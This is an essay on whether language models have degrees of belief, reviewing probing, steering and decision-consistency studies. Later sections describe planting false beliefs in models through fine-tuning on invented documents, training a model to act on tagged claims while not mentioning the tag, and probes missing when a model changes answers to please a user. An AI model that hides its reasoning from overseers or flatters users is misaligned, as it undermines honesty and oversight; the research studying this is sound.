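If the agent is indifferent between the gamble and a prize worth 0.7, its credence in F is 0.7.

Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's representation theorem*, argues that we should understand Ramsey's result as a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief, and that in many ways nobody has improved on it. But the method works only if the agent has beliefs and stable preferences, so it can't show that the agent has beliefs to measure. The prizes must also be worth the same to the agent whether or not the pump fails, so a spare pump would be a poor prize.

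A controller that works much like a thermostat could look up the failure rate for a pump's make and order a spare whenever the rate exceeds 0.08. Our pump's make has a rate of 0.10, so the controller orders one. The base rate has guided an action, and we could describe the controller as aiming to keep the water running. If that were enough to make the rate the controller's credence, the controller would be 10 percent confident that our pump will fail.

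A functional-role account can require more than this. Someone who is 10 percent confident that the pump will fail will order a cheap spare but perhaps not an expensive one, may warn a hospital that depends on the pump, and will become more confident on smelling hot oil. The controller uses its number in only one way, and the smell of hot oil doesn't change that.

Suppose engineers extend the controller so that it uses the failure rate for ordering, staffing and insurance, and weighs the costs sensibly each time. It still has no information about the oil. It then acts as a person with a credence of 0.10 would, and a functionalist should probably accept that it has that credence. This isn't a serious problem for the account, since an agent that knows only the make of the pump should also be 10 percent confident that it will fail. The same stored number would both record how often such pumps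 have failed and set the controller's confidence about this one. If the engineers then install a sensor and it detects hot oil, the confidence should rise while the recorded rate stays at 0.10. So the account excludes base rates and chance estimates that a system merely stores, but not those it uses as its confidence about a particular case.

Simulated credences are a harder case. Suppose a network is predicting the text of a report by a nervous engineer whose credence in F is 0.85, and it writes "order a spare today". Another program reads the report and places the order. The 0.85 helped cause the order, together with a wish to avoid a flood, but both the credence and the wish are the imagined engineer's. If the network were instead predicting a report by a cheerful salesman with the same vibration log, both the number and the recommendation might change.

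To exclude the 0.85, we have to require that a credence work together with the system's own aims. But deciding which aims are the system's own is at least as hard as deciding which credences are. A chatbot that always writes as one Assistant presents both the Assistant's confidence and its wish to be helpful, and it would be odd to attribute one to the system and the other only to a character.

### Making sense of the whole system

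Interpretationists assign beliefs and aims together, so they don't have to settle the system's aims first. Herrmann and Levinstein describe two versions of this approach. Donald Davidson held that an interpreter must start by assuming that the subject mostly believes truths, since otherwise the interpreter couldn't work out what any of the subject's beliefs were about. David Lewis also expected interpreters to ascribe the errors they would have made themselves with the subject's evidence and training.

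This approach excludes a number that explains only one part of a system's behaviour. If a system schedules early repairs for pumps with hot oil and leaves other pumps of the same make alone, a credence of 0.10 for every pump explains its behaviour poorly. Similarly, the nervous engineer's 0.85 may explain only one report.

Smolin and Wilder tested this idea by giving language models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments that might favour one condition over another. For each case they asked for 16 responses, three about probability and 13 decisions. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, a doctor should order a test when the probability of disease exceeds 20 percent if that threshold is stated directly, if a missed case is four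 times as bad as a false alarm, or if a bet on disease wins four points when right and loses one when wrong.

The researchers then looked for a single number per case that could predict all the responses, and required that a higher number make a "yes" more likely. They inferred the number from some responses and used it to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. Predictions for the best models also held up for a wording or an area they had left out when fitting their formula.

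On an interpretationist view, this is good evidence that these models have degrees of belief about patients and werewolves, but it doesn't rule out rival explanations. A program could give each patient the rate of kidney disease in their age group and apply each decision rule to that rate. That one number would perfectly predict all 16 of the program's responses for that patient. An average doctor's opinion would predict a network's responses just as well if the network computed that opinion for every patient and always acted on it. An interpretationist may reply that these systems really do have crude or borrowed credences. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

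### One pattern of choice, several sets of numbers

A more general difficulty is that the representation theorems used to reconstruct an agent's credences from its preferences don't rule out other descriptions of the agent. These theorems treat the agent as maximizing expected utility, the average value of an act's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Realism and representations in decision theory* starts from the philosopher Lyle Zynda's example of an agent whose choices fit this description but can also be described as maximizing a different quantity, calculated with credences that break the probability axioms.

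We can construct a case like this for the pump by replacing each credence p with d = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 for an impossibility to 10 for a certainty. A credence of 0.70 in F becomes 7.3, and one of 0.30 in not-F becomes 3.7. These sum to 11, but "F or not-F" is certain and gets 10, so the new numbers aren't additive. An agent that uses (d − 1)/9 wherever the usual theory uses p will still make the same choices, so we can't tell from its behaviour which scale it "really" has.

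The paper asks whether such alternatives are different psychological models or only different notations for one. For the scale from 1 to 10, the difference seems to be only notation, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. But a scale can matter in practice when a system has to compare its confidence with a stated threshold. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models' choices varied with a shared number, but the models often switched from "no" to "yes" at the wrong point, for example by requiring more confidence for a bet than for an equivalent decision. They suggest that these models have degrees of belief but may not hold them as probabilities.

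Changing the credences and the values together is more damaging. Let an act be worth x to the agent if the pump fails and y if it doesn't. Then

0.7x + 0.3y = 0.5(1.4x) + 0.5(0.6y).

The agent on the left has the network's own credence from the earlier table. The agent on the right uses the base rate of 0.50, but cares 40 percent more about everything that happens in a failure and 40 percent less about everything else. They rank all possible acts identically, but their states of mind differ because they disagree about how likely the pump is to fail.

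An interpreter can rule out the second description by assuming, as Ramsey's method does, that the agent values a dollar equally whether or not the pump fails. That is sensible for a person with ordinary motives, but there is less reason to assume it about a network whose motives, if any, came from training. Looking inside the network could help the interpreter choose between the descriptions. Some philosophers instead treat degree of belief as a primitive concept, justified by its use in our best theory of rational belief and decision. They may be right that it can't be defined in terms of behaviour, but someone facing five coherent numbers in a network still needs a way to recognize a credence.

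### Four standards for a representation

In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed conditions that an internal representation in a language model should meet, to a greater or lesser degree, before we treat it as belief-like. They looked at internal representations because researchers can read every activation in a language model, change it and run the same input again, which nobody can do with a person.

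The first requirement is accuracy. The values a probe reads off should be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. Requiring only reasonable beliefs would be fairer to a model trained on misleading data, but would probably be much harder to test. Accuracy is easiest to check on settled facts, so this requirement doesn't directly test a model's opinions on free will or next decade's economy.

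Coherence, as they use the term, requires more than satisfying the probability axioms. The representation should also extend to logical combinations of sentences, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Otherwise we couldn't describe the model as viewing the world in roughly one way.

Uniformity requires that one method of decoding work across subjects, from cities to the sizes of numbers. The reason is practical. If a model encoded truth differently in every domain, we couldn't read its opinion in a domain where we didn't already know the answers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction for truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

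The remaining standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief when it generates text. In their example, someone is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true should recommend the umbrella. If researchers push that representation towards "false" and the model recommends the newspaper instead, they have evidence that the model uses the representation.

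*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) uses these standards to examine whether a model's explanation of a choice matches the pattern of its choices. Plausible explanations are easy to produce, which is a good reason to prefer several conditions for belief over a single one.

The standards exclude narrow rivals. A table of failure rates and a physical model of wear fail uniformity because they cover only pumps. The confidence of a well-informed typical author could pass all four standards. It is accurate on settled facts, coherent if the author reasons well, and available for every subject that people write about, and a network needs it to predict text. The umbrella test wouldn't exclude it either, because the researchers might have changed the network's estimate of what an imagined adviser thinks. The share of informed people who believe each claim could also pass, if each of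 those people is consistent.

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge part of this problem. They write that, on any usable test of accuracy, being accepted by the scientific community will coincide with being true. They hope the other standards will rule out some candidates, and they aim to find a representation that is useful to treat as a belief. For many purposes, a representation of an informed author's opinion would be just as useful, but not if the network had evidence about the pump that no such author had seen.

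### What the number is about

Subject matter is one of three further features that could help distinguish a credence from the remaining alternatives. A credence in F is about this pump this week, not about a collection of pump-weeks or somebody's mind.

An estimate of chance needs more care, because this pump can also have a chance of failing this week. As with Titelbaum's trip to the office, we need to know whether the number is part of the content of a belief or part of the attitude toward that content. The propositions "the chance that this pump fails is 0.60" and "the author is 85 percent sure" contain a number, but F does not. A rival quantity for F may therefore be part of the content of something else that the network believes, so when we ask whether a number is a credence, we have to say which proposition it would be a credence in.

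It is hard to tell what an activation is about, even when we can see what makes it change, because a competent author's opinion and the pump's condition usually change together. Researchers have to find cases where only one of them changes, such as a crack that appears in the sensor data but not in anything the author has read. Even then, an activation that changes with the sensor data might be about the pump or about the data.

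### Which way the influence runs

Another sign that a number is the network's own credence in F is that it depends on the failure rate for the pump's make, while that rate hardly depends on it. Suppose the network learns that a clerk miscounted and that the make fails in 30 percent of weeks instead of 10 percent. Unless the network has better evidence about this pump, its credence in F should rise. Learning that this pump failed should raise the credence to 1 but hardly change the rate. With 100 failures in 1,000 recorded weeks, one more week with a failure changes the rate from 0.100 to 101/1,001, or about 0.101.

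Under Lewis's Principal Principle, credence should similarly depend on estimates of chance, and not the other way around. An engineer shouldn't conclude that the metal is weaker just because she has become more worried about it, though she can learn about the metal from whatever worried her. If researchers could raise a network's credence in F directly, without giving it any evidence, its estimates of the pump's chance of failure and the fleet's failure rate should not change. If they raised either estimate instead, its credence in F should rise too, provided the network had no better evidence about F.

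This would separate a credence from a frequency, a base rate or a chance, but not from a simulated credence, because a sensible author who hears about the clerk's mistake will also become more confident of a failure. The useful cases are again those where the network has read the correction and the author hasn't. The network's own credence should then change, but its estimate of the author's credence should not.

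### Whose mistake is it?

The standard of error is the mark that comes closest to excluding all four. Suppose a network carries the number 0.95 for F, and the pump runs smoothly all week. Whether anything was inaccurate depends on what the number was:

| What the 0.95 is | What it has to match | After the quiet week |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency estimate or base rate | The share of failures in the class | May be exactly right |
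| Estimate of objective chance | The pump's chance of failure | May be exactly right |
| Simulated credence | The author's confidence | May be exactly right, though the author was inaccurate |
| Own credence | The truth about F | The network was inaccurate |

Anyone can score any number against any fact, so something about the system must make the truth of F the right standard for its number. One sign is how the system responds when it learns whether F is true. A network that reads on Sunday that the pump never failed should drop its credence in F to nearly zero and revise anything it had based on F, such as a plan to send a repair crew. It has much less reason to change its estimate of what the author thought on Monday, or of the chance of F at that time.

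Training history might also determine what a number inside a language model has to be right about. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the inference from what a process rewards to how a system succeeds. On their view, the number could be wrong about more than text, even though training rewards only the prediction of text. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things, partly because doing so helped our ancestors reproduce. Similarly, a state inside a network might have the function of being right about pumps, because that improves the network's predictions.

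They also discuss the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's condition that a representation must in principle be able to misrepresent. They consider it redundant for their purposes, since a model with a representation of truth could always give a sentence the wrong truth value. The condition seems more useful for separating credences from rivals, because a wrong failure rate misrepresents the fleet rather than the truth value of a sentence.

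The three marks are not enough to show that a system has credences. A spreadsheet could have a cell for this pump that starts from the fleet's rate, rises when someone enters "hot oil" and falls to zero if the week ends without a failure. The cell would respond to the right things in the right order, but few people would say that the spreadsheet believes anything. Requiring also that the system use the number to pursue its own aims across many kinds of decision rules out the spreadsheet, along with any number a network gives only to report an author's opinion. If a network's 0.70 met all these conditions, there would be a strong case for calling it the network's credence in F. A stable persona's credence would also meet them if the network used it for everything.

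### Are attributions of confidence literally true?

Keeling and Street reject two nonliteral readings of researchers' statements that a model is, for example, 75 percent confident. On the first, the statement is shorthand for the probability of the next token. This can't be right, because researchers attribute confidence in propositions about films and cities, not only about which word comes next. On the second, the statement means only that one can extract a well-calibrated number from the model, so that claims given 80 percent are true 80 percent of the time. This also seems wrong, because researchers say they want honest models, and some of them point out that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model's own confidence is distinct from that of the person it imitates.

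If attributions of credences to models are literal, they are all false unless models have credences. Keeling and Street think the best argument for model credences would be that they explain what models can do, such as finding their way around a simulated space and then describing it. In 2024 they found this explanation possible but unproven, since a model might instead rely on statistical patterns in language. Successful truth probes didn't settle the matter for them. A state that carries information about truth could in principle be a desire, if the system happened to want things that were true. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this doubt for recent models, because a desire for F to be true wouldn't normally make someone accept bets on F at just the right odds.

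Even if models have credences, the usual measurements may miss them, because the results depend on temperature, a setting that divides the logits before softmax turns them into probabilities. If "Yes" gets 0.75 and "No" 0.25 at a temperature of 1, "Yes" gets 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.63 at a temperature of 2. The user chooses the temperature, and it is hard to believe that lowering it makes the model more confident about the pump. Keeling and Street suggest using the training temperature, usually 1, and sampling from all the tokens. This removes the distortion, but they still see no mechanism that would make the share of "Yes" answers match a credence.

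Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that outputs need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that outputs "70 percent" isn't stating how confident it is. That would undermine attempts to learn a model's credences by asking for them, but it wouldn't by itself show that the activations contain no credences, because a creature could have opinions without being able to put them into words.

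Deflationists object instead that we are asking for one number where there may be several. Suppose a network uses 0.70 when it answers questions about the pump, 0.50 when it orders spares and 0.85 when it drafts reports. A deflationist holds that once we know which number the network uses for each task, no further fact makes one of the three its credence in F. People can be like this too, as when someone sincerely says that a glass floor is safe but refuses to step on it.

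*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) takes a related approach and models a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, instead of a single coherent view. If each view consistently assigns truth and falsehood, the weighted average of the views is coherent, by Joyce's result about such averages. So even a system with no settled opinion would supply a number for F that obeyed the axioms, and a deflationist could explain where the number came from without calling it a belief.

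Deflationism makes it hard to say whether a system is lying. We have to compare what it asserts with what it believes, and it might be lying by one of the three numbers and honest by another. It is also unclear whether this situation is common in capable models. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, and their predictions did not detectably improve. However, two numbers that usually moved together would have been hard to detect this way, and all their cases were single decisions about a yes-or-no question. The deflationist's description better fits the coin experiments, in which the same 64 tosses counted for very different amounts depending on the question. A network may have a definite credence that a patient has kidney disease but no definite credence that a coin will land heads.

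## Which tests can separate a credence from its rivals?

Researchers who find a coherent number for F, the proposition that the pump fails this week, can alter what the network reads or computes and see how the number changes. A credence should change differently from its rivals. The table gives predictions for four such alterations, based on the definitions and a few assumptions rather than experiments.

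| | Reliable report that the pump failed | New evidence about this pump only | Different assumed author | Researchers raise the number in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own credence | Rises to nearly 1 | Changes | Stays the same | Repairs, orders and bets on this pump change, but the fleet's rate doesn't |
| Frequency estimate for the fleet | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Stays the same | Answers about the fleet change, and so do forecasts for pumps without better evidence |
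| Base rate for a fixed class | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Stays the same | Answers about the class change, and so do forecasts for members without better evidence |
| Estimate of Monday's chance | Stays the same if the network knew the chance | Changes if the evidence bears on the pump's condition | Stays the same | Forecasts for this pump change until the network learns the outcome |
| Simulated credence | Changes only if the author hears of it | Changes only if the author hears of it | Changes | The author's text changes, but the network's own decisions don't |

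"Nearly 1" depends on how reliable the source is. If the control room is right 99 percent of the time, whether or not the pump failed, a credence of 0.70 should rise to 0.693/(0.693 + 0.003), or about 0.996. The cells for the fleet and the class apply to large collections. With only ten recorded weeks, three of them with failures, one more week with a failure would raise the rate from 0.30 to 0.36.

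The time of the chance has to be stated, because by Sunday a failure that happened on Thursday has a chance of 1. News of the failure can change a network's estimate of what the chance was on Monday, though not that chance itself. A network that thought the chance was equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 should raise its estimate from 0.50 to 0.68, as with the coins. Its credence in the failure should rise to nearly 1, so the estimate and the credence still differ.

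New evidence about this pump could be the smell of hot oil. Researchers have to fix the reference class before the test, since they could otherwise move the pump into the class of pumps that smell of hot oil and get a new base rate. The smell should not change the credence if the network already knows the pump's chance of failure and the smell is evidence about whether the pump will fail only because it is evidence about that chance.

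The column for authors assumes that the facts stay the same and that researchers assign the author at random. Otherwise the network could reasonably treat a nervous author as evidence of a bad pump, since the waterworks might send its most nervous engineer to its worst pumps. The last column assumes that researchers can change one number and nothing else, which is the hardest of these conditions to meet.

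### The outcome-report test

A report of the outcome is the most useful of the four changes, because it separates a credence from all its rivals at once if the assumed author doesn't know about the report. Suppose an engineer signs the pump's file on Monday and goes on leave. Researchers train a probe on other pumps, fix its weights and read its output for F. They then add a line from the control room, dated Friday, reporting that the pump failed on Thursday. If the probe's output stays at 0.85, the probe has probably found the engineer's opinion, but if the output rises from 0.70 to 0.99, it may have found the network's own credence.

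Researchers should finish training the probe before the network reads the new line. Once the network has read it, the network almost certainly represents the failure somewhere, so a probe trained then would find the failure whatever the earlier number was. Researchers also need a version of the file in which a different pump failed, in case the probe only responds to the word "failed".

The test still has two problems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so the number might rise because the network is role-playing. The test also needs an author who lacks some of the information the network has. A chatbot's Assistant persona has access to the whole conversation, so researchers can't easily give the network information without also giving it to the Assistant.

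Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, ran a similar experiment with colours instead of probabilities. Two characters each paint a cup, and an observer sees only one of them do it. When the researchers switched which painter the observer saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about the observer's belief in 99 percent of cases. The simulated opinion followed what the character had seen, as the table predicts. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) traced how models do this, and according to Steele and colleagues, the model looks back at the action the character observed when asked about the belief.

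Their other results are a reason for caution about the table's last column. They gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", and searched for the small part of the activations that holds the colour. Copying this part from one example to another changed the model's answer to the copied colour. But a part they found using questions about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real colour, and vice versa, at 87 to 95 percent of full strength.

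A different part of the activations, at the end of the question, determined whether the model reported the belief or the reality. When the researchers removed the part for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96 percent to zero. If networks store probabilities in the same way, raising the stored probability of F might change both what the network writes for the engineer and what it predicts about the pump, and researchers couldn't tell from those changes whose probability it was.

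### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder's test, whose cases were patients, werewolf suspects and social science experiments, instead keeps each case fixed and changes only the question. One hidden number per case, here called z, has to account for all 16 answers.

Their statistical model treats the 16 answers as independent once z is known, so z has to explain everything the answers have in common. A stated probability varies randomly around z. For a yes-or-no decision,

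logit P(yes) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(z) is the natural logarithm of the odds, z/(1 − z). Because β is positive, a higher z always makes a "yes" more likely. The answers are evenly split when logit(z) = −α/β. For example, if that happens at z = 0.20 and β is 4, a doctor's probability of ordering a test is about 0.04 when z = 0.10 and 0.90 when z = 0.30. A larger β makes the switch sharper.

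Without a restriction like this, the test would be worthless, because one number can encode any set of answers, for example by listing them in its first 16 decimal places. When Smolin and Wilder allowed more flexible curves that still rose with z, their predictions hardly improved.

One of the 13 decisions, such as whether to screen this patient, came with no stated rule. The other 12 came with a threshold of 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 percent, given either directly or through penalties for errors or a bet. The researchers fitted the formulas on most of the cases. For the rest, they inferred z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the three answers.

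Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. It was 0.8 to 0.95 for the most capable models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For those models, the predictions also explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

To predict answers to unfamiliar kinds of question, they used one formula for all the decisions with a stated rule:

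logit P(yes) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(t)],

where t is the threshold that the instructions imply. They could then fit α and β to decisions about costs and thresholds and predict bets, or fit them to patients and werewolves and predict experiments. For the most capable models, the predictions still explained roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation, even when the wording and the subject were both new. A shortcut that works only for one type of question would not transfer like this.

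Simply asking for a probability also worked well. For the best models, this one answer gave more than 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Researchers can therefore measure z in these models with fairly little effort, whatever z is.

The last experiment tested whether z is a property of the model or of a single run. For each of 30 cases per area, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, without having to settle on a number. Each model then gave a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

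They also asked all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers generally predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning, but they usually still predicted one another to some extent when they followed different reasoning. So both the weights and the text so far contribute to z.

### Which rivals could be the hidden number?

Smolin and Wilder did not compare z with the other quantities in the table, so this is an analysis of their design, not one of their findings. Within a case, they kept the evidence and the assumed author the same and never reported the outcome, so they made none of the table's four changes.

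Objective chance is the weakest rival here. Each patient already has kidney disease or doesn't, and the game has already assigned each player a role, so the present chance is 0 or 1. A z of 0.4 could still match an earlier chance. In the paper's example game, two werewolves are hidden among the six other living players, so the random deal gives each of the six the same 1/3 chance of being a werewolf. Researchers could rule out that chance by checking whether z differs between two players at the same point in one game.

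A base rate is harder to exclude, especially for the patients. Each file contains about a dozen facts, such as age, smoking, blood pressure and salt intake. A doctor with only this file could hardly do better than the rate of kidney disease among people with the same facts, so a sensible credence would equal the base rate for that very narrow class. More decisions about the same file wouldn't separate the two, but adding a laboratory's confirmation of the disease might. If z is a credence, it should then rise to nearly 1 in all 16 answers, while the rate for the class should stay the same.

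The hidden number z could also be a persona's credence, because the same chatbot persona presumably gave every answer. If researchers repeated the experiment with a persona who thinks doctors overdiagnose kidney disease, z would probably be lower for every patient. To find out whether the network had kept its own estimate, they would need some behaviour outside the persona's answers that still followed the old z. A chatbot that only answers questions may have no such behaviour.

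### Does the stated reason move the choice?

Another test is to delete evidence and see whether the number changes. If deleting the pump's make from the file changes the number but deleting the mention of hot oil doesn't, the number is probably a base rate. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* gives a reason not to rely on the model's own answer about which fact mattered most, though asking would be easier.

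In that study, Gabriel Freedman and Francesca Toni had models from four families choose between two options rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Every choice involved a trade-off. The researchers varied the subject (drugs, public policy or software), the order of the attributes, which option came first, and whether the model ran in a reasoning mode. They also asked each model to name the attribute that mattered most.

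From 400 problems on each subject, they estimated how much weight a model gave to each attribute:

logit P(choose A) = constant + Σ (weight × difference in rating).

The formula predicted 80.4 percent of choices on new problems. The researchers treated the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice as the operative reason, and the models named that attribute only 61.0 percent of the time.

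Some of this disagreement is harmless, since two attributes can matter almost equally. The models named an attribute other than the operative one 42.0 percent of the time when the operative attribute had the smallest lead, compared with 11.0 percent when it had the largest. But in 314 cases where the named and operative attributes differed, removing the operative attribute changed the choice 59.2 percent of the time, while removing the named one changed it 36.0 percent of the time. When one attribute was irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3 percent of cases, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

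Freedman and Toni cautiously conclude that the models have "superficial beliefs", meaning stable priorities, within a narrow kind of decision, that the models can only partly report. These priorities are not credences, because a heavy weight on safety could mean either that the model thinks safety strongly affects how patients fare or that it cares especially about avoiding harm. The study still helps with testing credences, because it shows that researchers should remove a piece of evidence as well as asking the model about it.

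### Changing the activations

A more direct test is to steer the network by adding a direction to its activations. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering along a truth direction almost always made models switch between "True" and "False", except in a Qwen model. But a direction that only favoured the word "True" would have the same effect, so a switched label is weak evidence that the network's belief changed.

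Better controls can help. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends paraphrases, matched statements with reversed labels, and equally large pushes in random directions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much more a push changes the probability of correct words than that of random words, so a general disturbance doesn't count as success.

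Directions that researchers find by requiring coherence have been relatively poor at steering models. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts two earlier studies that compared contrast-consistent search, which requires a statement and its negation to have opposite values, with a simpler method. The simpler method subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, and the resulting direction steered the models better in both studies. In these comparisons, at least, requiring coherence did not identify the activations that mattered most for behaviour.

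A direction can also track truth across many kinds of statement without being the one the network uses. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction (for example, that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor). A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, so "true in the story" and "true" share much of their representation. One would expect this if the probes tracked a rival to credence, such as whether a statement holds in some world, not necessarily ours.

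These probes mostly failed to detect when a model changed its answer to please a user. A probe trained on all the data together did well on all of it, so a general direction exists. But when Ying and colleagues steered a small Llama model on factual questions, most directions specific to one type of data slightly improved its preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly worsened it. They suggest that the general direction may be only a blend of the specific directions that affect the model's answers. If so, a probe that works on every subject could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity but fail their standard of use.

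*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) studied when models decline to answer, a decision that ought to depend on confidence. The models answered factual questions with four options, then saw the same questions again with a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o's first-round confidence predicted when it would decline much better than question difficulty did. Each extra 10 percentage points of confidence made declining about 12 points less likely.

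They then steered Gemma 3 27B. The model declined to answer 66.5 percent of the time when steered strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0 percent of the time when steered strongly towards high confidence. They estimated statistically that shifts in confidence accounted for about two thirds of the effect, and changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision for about a quarter.

The breakdown is less informative than it looks, because the measure of shifted confidence included the probability of the fifth option, which was to decline. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so any intervention that lowered the fifth option's probability enough had to make it decline less often.

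The first-round results are better evidence, because the model had no option to decline when the researchers measured its confidence. But they don't rule out a frequency estimate. A model could decide when to decline by estimating how often it answers that kind of question correctly, without assessing its answer to the question at hand.

### New authors and planted facts

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* partially tests the table's column for authors. Fine-tuning a Llama model to play historical characters hardly changed a truth probe's readings of the characters' false beliefs. The researchers also trained a probe to separate false claims a character would have accepted from those the character would have rejected, and its direction was almost exactly orthogonal to the truth direction. The network apparently represented what a character such as Darwin would accept separately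 from what is true, which is necessary if a change of author is to affect one and not the other.

The separation weakened with deeper character training. The model then reasoned from the character's false beliefs 70 percent of the time, compared with 34.5 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. It also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Training that changes the weights this much may change not only the author but also what the network takes to be true, in which case its own credences should change too.

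In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B take 24 false claims of varying plausibility to be true, one at a time. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used three methods: a persuasive prompt, direct edits to the weights that store a fact, and fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that presupposed the claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

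The researchers used three criteria to measure how deeply the model held a claim. The first was whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The second was whether it kept the claim when told that someone had trained it on something false, or when a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The third was whether its activations for the claim resembled those for known truths.

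Direct editing did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the claims in tasks but often gave them up under pressure. Fine-tuned models usually passed both tests, except on absurd claims. For example, a model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but labeled it false when asked to find the errors in a text.

Ordinary truth probes didn't separate the deep cases from the shallow ones. They classified most of the planted claims as true both after fine-tuning and after prompting, although the prompted models quickly abandoned them. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues searched for any direction that separated planted falsehoods from truths, including true claims planted in the same way. The resulting probe identified most of the falsehoods planted by fine-tuning but missed the most plausible ones. They note that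 a detectable difference needn't mean disbelief. The invented documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

This is good evidence that a model can hold some planted claims about as firmly as it holds ordinary knowledge. But it doesn't distinguish a credence from an estimate of what most documents assert, because 40,000 documents change both. Researchers could separate the two by keeping the number of documents fixed and changing how trustworthy their sources are. If the network later learned that one careless website had published all 40,000, its credence should fall, but its estimate of what most documents assert should not.

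Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any claim inside a special tag in its prompt. They counted a response as a success if it relied on the claim and neither the answer nor the written reasoning mentioned the tag. On claims absent from the training data, the success rate on simple questions rose from 9 percent to 86 percent as they increased the number of training claims to 10,000. Words such as "false" and "wrong" became less prominent in their readings of the activations, which suggests that the model wasn't rejecting the claims internally.

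Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for relying on a claim without mentioning the tag. The success rate rose further on some tests, but they warn that the model might have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before. Training a model to pass a test of belief makes the test less informative.

### A simulation that passes every test

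Each of these tests can expose an incomplete simulation. The engineer on leave doesn't hear that the pump failed. A salesman's optimism disappears when the file has a different author. An opinion that the network computes only to write one report doesn't affect which spare parts it orders.

But suppose a network always simulates the same engineer, who reads everything the network reads and makes all of its decisions. She wants to keep the water running and revises her opinions sensibly. She weighs evidence about a coin correctly, whether it comes from two tosses or 64. When the control room reports a failure, her credence in F rises to nearly 1. Researchers who raise that credence in the activations change every order, bet and repair that depends on the pump, but not the estimated failure rate for the fleet. A single value of z for each case predicts all her answers. If researchers fine-tune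 the network on convincing false documents, she defends the documents' claims and acts on them.

Only the test with a new author would remain, and it might not help. If researchers asked the network to write as a cheerful salesman, it would also compute the salesman's opinion, but the engineer would still order the parts. Her credence would stay the same, as the table predicts for the network's own credence. If researchers instead replaced her with the salesman in every decision, they would change whatever guides the network's behaviour, and one could describe that equally well as a change of author or as a change in the network's beliefs.
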